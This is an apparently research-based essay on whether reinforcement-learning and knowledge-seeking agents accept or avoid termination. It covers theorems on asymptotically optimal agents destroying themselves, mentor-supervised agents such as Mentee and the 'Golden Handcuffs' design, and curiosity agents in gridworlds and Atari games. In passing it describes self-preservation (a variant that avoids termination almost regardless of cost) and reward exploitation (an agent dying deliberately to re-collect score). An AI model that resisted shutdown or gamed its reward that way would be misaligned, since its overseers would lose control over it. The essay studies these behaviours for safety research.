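An agent that accepts termination sacrifices nothing to prevent it and, by its own measure, loses nothing when it happens. An agent that still values continuing can also be terminated, because an action it takes for some other reason turns out to be fatal. That agent may lose nearly everything it was running for. The two cases can look alike from outside, since neither agent tries to stay running.

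### A guarantee that destroys the agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a standard guarantee of good performance makes such accidents almost unavoidable. The guarantee, strong asymptotic optimality, applies to reward-seeking agents with rewards between 0 and 1. It requires that in every computable environment, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward approaches the most that any policy could still get from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap meets this standard because no policy could do better from there.

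The theorem also assumes that rewards in the true environment can't stay near the maximum forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. A reward of 1 may still occur infinitely often, as long as such rewards don't fill nearly all of the future that the agent takes into account.

Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. They call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible.

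Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and can pull a red lever. Each pull has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent and otherwise does nothing. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that the agent pulls the lever three times and never again. Now imagine another environment that is identical up to the fourth pull, which brings a reward of 1 on every later step. A computer could simulate this environment too, so the guarantee covers it. The agent never makes the fourth pull, so it has the same experiences and acts the same way in both environments. In the imagined one, it earns 0.5 forever even though it could start earning 1 per step at any time by pulling the lever again, which breaks the guarantee.

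The same reasoning applies to the fifth pull and the five-hundredth, and to any finite sequence of actions. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the chance. If each try has a probability of at least ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n tries is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which goes to zero. For the lever, this is 37 per cent after 100 pulls. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already had near-perfect rewards would lose almost nothing by ignoring the imagined lever.

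Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that need to be optimal only on average over time. They also report that the three asymptotically optimal agents they consider most interesting try everything even where heaven exists. Two of these, BayesExp and Inq, use the information-seeking agent's policy when they explore. The third uses Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acting for a while as if it were true.

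The theorem gives no deadline, and it uses "incapacitated" more broadly than ordinary speech does. An event counts as inaccessible if the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. This would happen if someone dismantled the lever, or if the risk from each pull shrank quickly enough towards zero. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capacity before it had no way to destroy itself, since even a pen gives a person that power. They concede that, under a particular definition of destruction, the event might become inaccessible for some obscure reason other than true incapacitation.

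The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues show why with a simplified version that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though there is an even chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the start and returning to the safe one if it fails is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts giving rewards at step 150, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what asymptotic optimality leads to.

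### Why the theorem doesn't cover an information-seeker

Because a pure information-seeker ignores reward, it may fail to collect reward even in a world it understands completely. So when Leike and Hutter describe both kinds of knowledge-seeker as strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments, they can only mean optimal at seeking knowledge.

Simply replacing reward with information in the proof doesn't work either. The proof relies on an imagined environment that gives the agent maximum reward forever, but no environment can keep supplying information at a constant rate if the agent's prior has finite entropy.

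If the agent knows that pulling the lever has a 1 per cent risk of ending it and does nothing else, it has no reason to pull it. With a broader hypothesis class, the agent might assign a one-in-a-million chance to the next pull doing something new. It would then expect to learn about 0.00002 bits from that pull. But the risk reduces what it expects to learn elsewhere by 1 per cent, so it leaves the lever alone until that amount falls below about 0.002 bits.

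The agent may still end up destroyed. Suppose it discounts geometrically and uses a finite-entropy prior over all computable environments. The value of continuing must then shrink towards zero if the agent survives. But some hypothesis always predicts a surprise on the next pull, and that hypothesis keeps its weight relative to the truth until the agent makes the pull. Leaving the lever alone would therefore keep the value of continuing above a fixed positive amount, which is a contradiction. So the agent seems bound to keep returning to the lever for as long as it remains available, and eventually to die there. (This argument and the lever calculation appear in none of the papers.)

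The two agents lose very different amounts when the lever destroys them. The asymptotically optimal agent gives up a reward of 0.5 per step. The information-seeker pulls the lever only when it has little else left to learn, so it is already close to accepting termination.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human operator. Mentee has hypotheses about both the environment and its mentor's behavior. It estimates how much it would learn about them by letting the mentor act for various lengths of time, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward.

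Both of Mentee's priors have finite entropy, so its probability of handing over control goes to zero, as Inq's probability of exploring does. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's if its discounting keeps its effective horizon bounded. They don't prove that Mentee is safe overall. It won't explore recklessly, but it could still end up in danger while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

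The test of Mentee used a 10 × 10 grid. Dispensers at least five moves from the start had a 75 per cent chance of giving a reward of 1, and each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson-sampling agent, while handing control to the mentor on only about 7 per cent of steps. The three rival agents explored until they fell into traps.

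The comparison favours Mentee because only Mentee had help from a mentor that knew where the traps were. The agents also kept receiving percepts and penalties in the traps, so the traps weren't terminations in the sense that percepts stop.

A knowledge-seeker that explored only through a mentor would learn only what the mentor was willing to try. It would then accept termination while much was still unknown to it, as the agent at the coin machine does when its lever jams.

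Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, take a different approach to irrecoverable states. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose. If its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until the prediction recovers. For example, if L is 99 and the agent otherwise expects rewards of 1, a 2 per cent chance of receiving −99 forever is enough to bring in the mentor.

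The agent also lets a mentor explore at random times. At step t, it starts a mentoring period with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, with a total shortfall that grows more slowly than time. They also prove that its own reward-maximising policy never triggers a simple kind of event that no mentor has triggered before. An event counts as simple if a short computer program could recognise it.

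The need for a mentor fades slowly. With γ = 0.99, their formulas imply that a mentor is in control about 70 per cent of the time around step one million and about 4 per cent around step 10^12.

When something unprecedented happens, an agent's hypotheses tend to disagree about what will follow. An information-seeker values that disagreement, while Ebtekar and Cohen's agent avoids it because one of the possibilities is −L. They also mention a variant that assigns −L to missing percepts, which would make the agent avoid termination almost regardless of what it had to give up.

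### Knowledge-seekers in gridworlds

Orseau and colleagues report that the information-seeking agent behaved as expected in various toy experiments. Aslanides gives detailed results for two entropy-seeking agents, Shannon and Square, and a simplified version of the information-seeking agent. Shannon scores a percept with probability ξ by log₂(1/ξ), as in V_H, while Square scores it directly by how low ξ is.

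In the noise experiment mentioned earlier, Aslanides put the random tile next to the starting position. The tile generated percepts from such a large set that each was less probable than anything the agents expected to see elsewhere. The entropy-seekers therefore stayed to watch it, while the information-seeker explored.

The main comparison used a 10 × 10 maze with one dispenser, which gave a reward at random three-quarters of the time. Each agent looked six steps ahead and ran for 200 steps. In one version, the agents knew the maze's layout and had to find the dispenser. In the other, they also had to learn the layout, treating each tile as a separate unknown. The table shows the average percentage of reachable tiles that each agent visited over 50 runs, with the standard deviation.

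| Agent | Only the dispenser is unknown | Every tile is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeker | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeker (Square) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeker (Shannon) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

In the first version, the agents had nothing left to learn once they found the dispenser. The entropy-seekers stayed beside it because its payouts remained unpredictable. For the information-seeker, all actions then had equal value, so it wandered at random. Its scores therefore varied widely, since it sometimes found the dispenser before it had seen much of the maze. In the second version, the information-seeker learned nothing about the other tiles from finding the dispenser, so it kept exploring.

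Part of Shannon's low score may come from the software. The planner needed an upper limit on each agent's utility, but Shannon's utility has none, so Aslanides chose an arbitrary one. Aslanides also couldn't explain why both entropy-seekers collected more reward than an agent designed to seek reward, though a bug in the planner seemed unlikely.

None of these runs tested termination. Aslanides' software includes trap tiles, but the knowledge-seeking experiments report none. Each run stopped after 200 steps, but the agents always planned six steps ahead and didn't take that ending into account.

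The random walk shows how an agent that accepts termination can wander into it. If a reachable tile in the maze had been deadly, an agent that knew this and had nothing left to learn would have had no reason to avoid the tile. Given enough time, its random walk would have taken it there.

Aslanides describes a separate demonstration in which a reward-seeker strongly believes that the tiles next to it are traps. It stays in its corner for the whole run, where it loses 1 point per step, because it would lose 5 points per step forever in a trap. An information-seeker with the same beliefs would step out, because it can learn nothing in its corner but might learn something from the suspected trap.

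### Curiosity in video games

In two studies from 2018, curious agents played games in which they could die. These agents were neural networks that learned by trial and error, not ideal Bayesian planners, and they sought prediction error instead of information gain. When they died, the game restarted, but they kept what they had learned.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the game's rewards. Each agent predicted features of the next observation and received its prediction error as reward.

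They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal what the designers want. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air to destroy bricks, a reward of 1 for each step alive is enough to produce a high score. If every reward is negative, an agent that sees the signal will try to end the game as quickly as possible. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI depends on the sign of the reward in the same way. Without the signal, death was "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring".

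The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues attribute this to the restart, which returned an agent to an opening it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, losing the last life restored the original wall of bricks, while staying alive produced increasingly complicated patterns. When one agent controlled both paddles in Pong, it learned to keep the ball in play so long that the emulator broke. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, even against the built-in opponent, the agent tried to prolong the game rather than win.

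This explanation fits the behaviour, but the study didn't test it by varying how familiar the restart point was. If the explanation is correct, an agent that restarted somewhere new each time would have a reason to seek death.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty differently. One network, with fixed random settings, turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error is the measure of novelty. It is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as the second network trains on similar ones. Because the fixed network always produces the same numbers for the same observation, random events don't keep the error high.

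The change made a large difference in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of locked rooms and deadly obstacles. The new agent averaged 8,152 points, while a similar agent that learned to predict the next observation averaged 400. Like the entropy-seeker, the second agent was attracted to noise. The experimenters had made the controls slightly unreliable, and it ended up hovering at the boundary between two rooms, where it could never predict whether its next step would take it across.

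The same study tested the effect of treating a game over as the end of all future novelty. With no game score to pursue, agents found more rooms when they counted the novelty expected after a game over than when they didn't. One agent that counted it found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player attempting a difficult jump towards a suspected secret room. If a game over reduces all future novelty to zero, the player may become too cautious to try, even though a game over only means replaying the familiar part of the game.

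If an agent kept counting score after a game over, it might collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat the cycle forever. The combined agent therefore stopped counting score at a game over but kept counting novelty.

Once some agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, passed between laser gates or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach and therefore rare in the agents' experience. The novelty measure also rose when an agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. An ideal information-seeker would lose interest in the skull once it knew how the skull moved, but an agent whose network still predicts rare scenes badly has a reason to go back.

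For a curious agent that keeps its memory, a game over is closer to a pause than to termination. Suppose it needs 100 steps to return to the unexplored part of a game and learns nothing on the way. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, it loses about 63 per cent of the value of continuing if it dies. With γ = 0.999, it loses about 10 per cent. The study used both values, and in the runs without a game score, agents with γ = 0.999 found more rooms.
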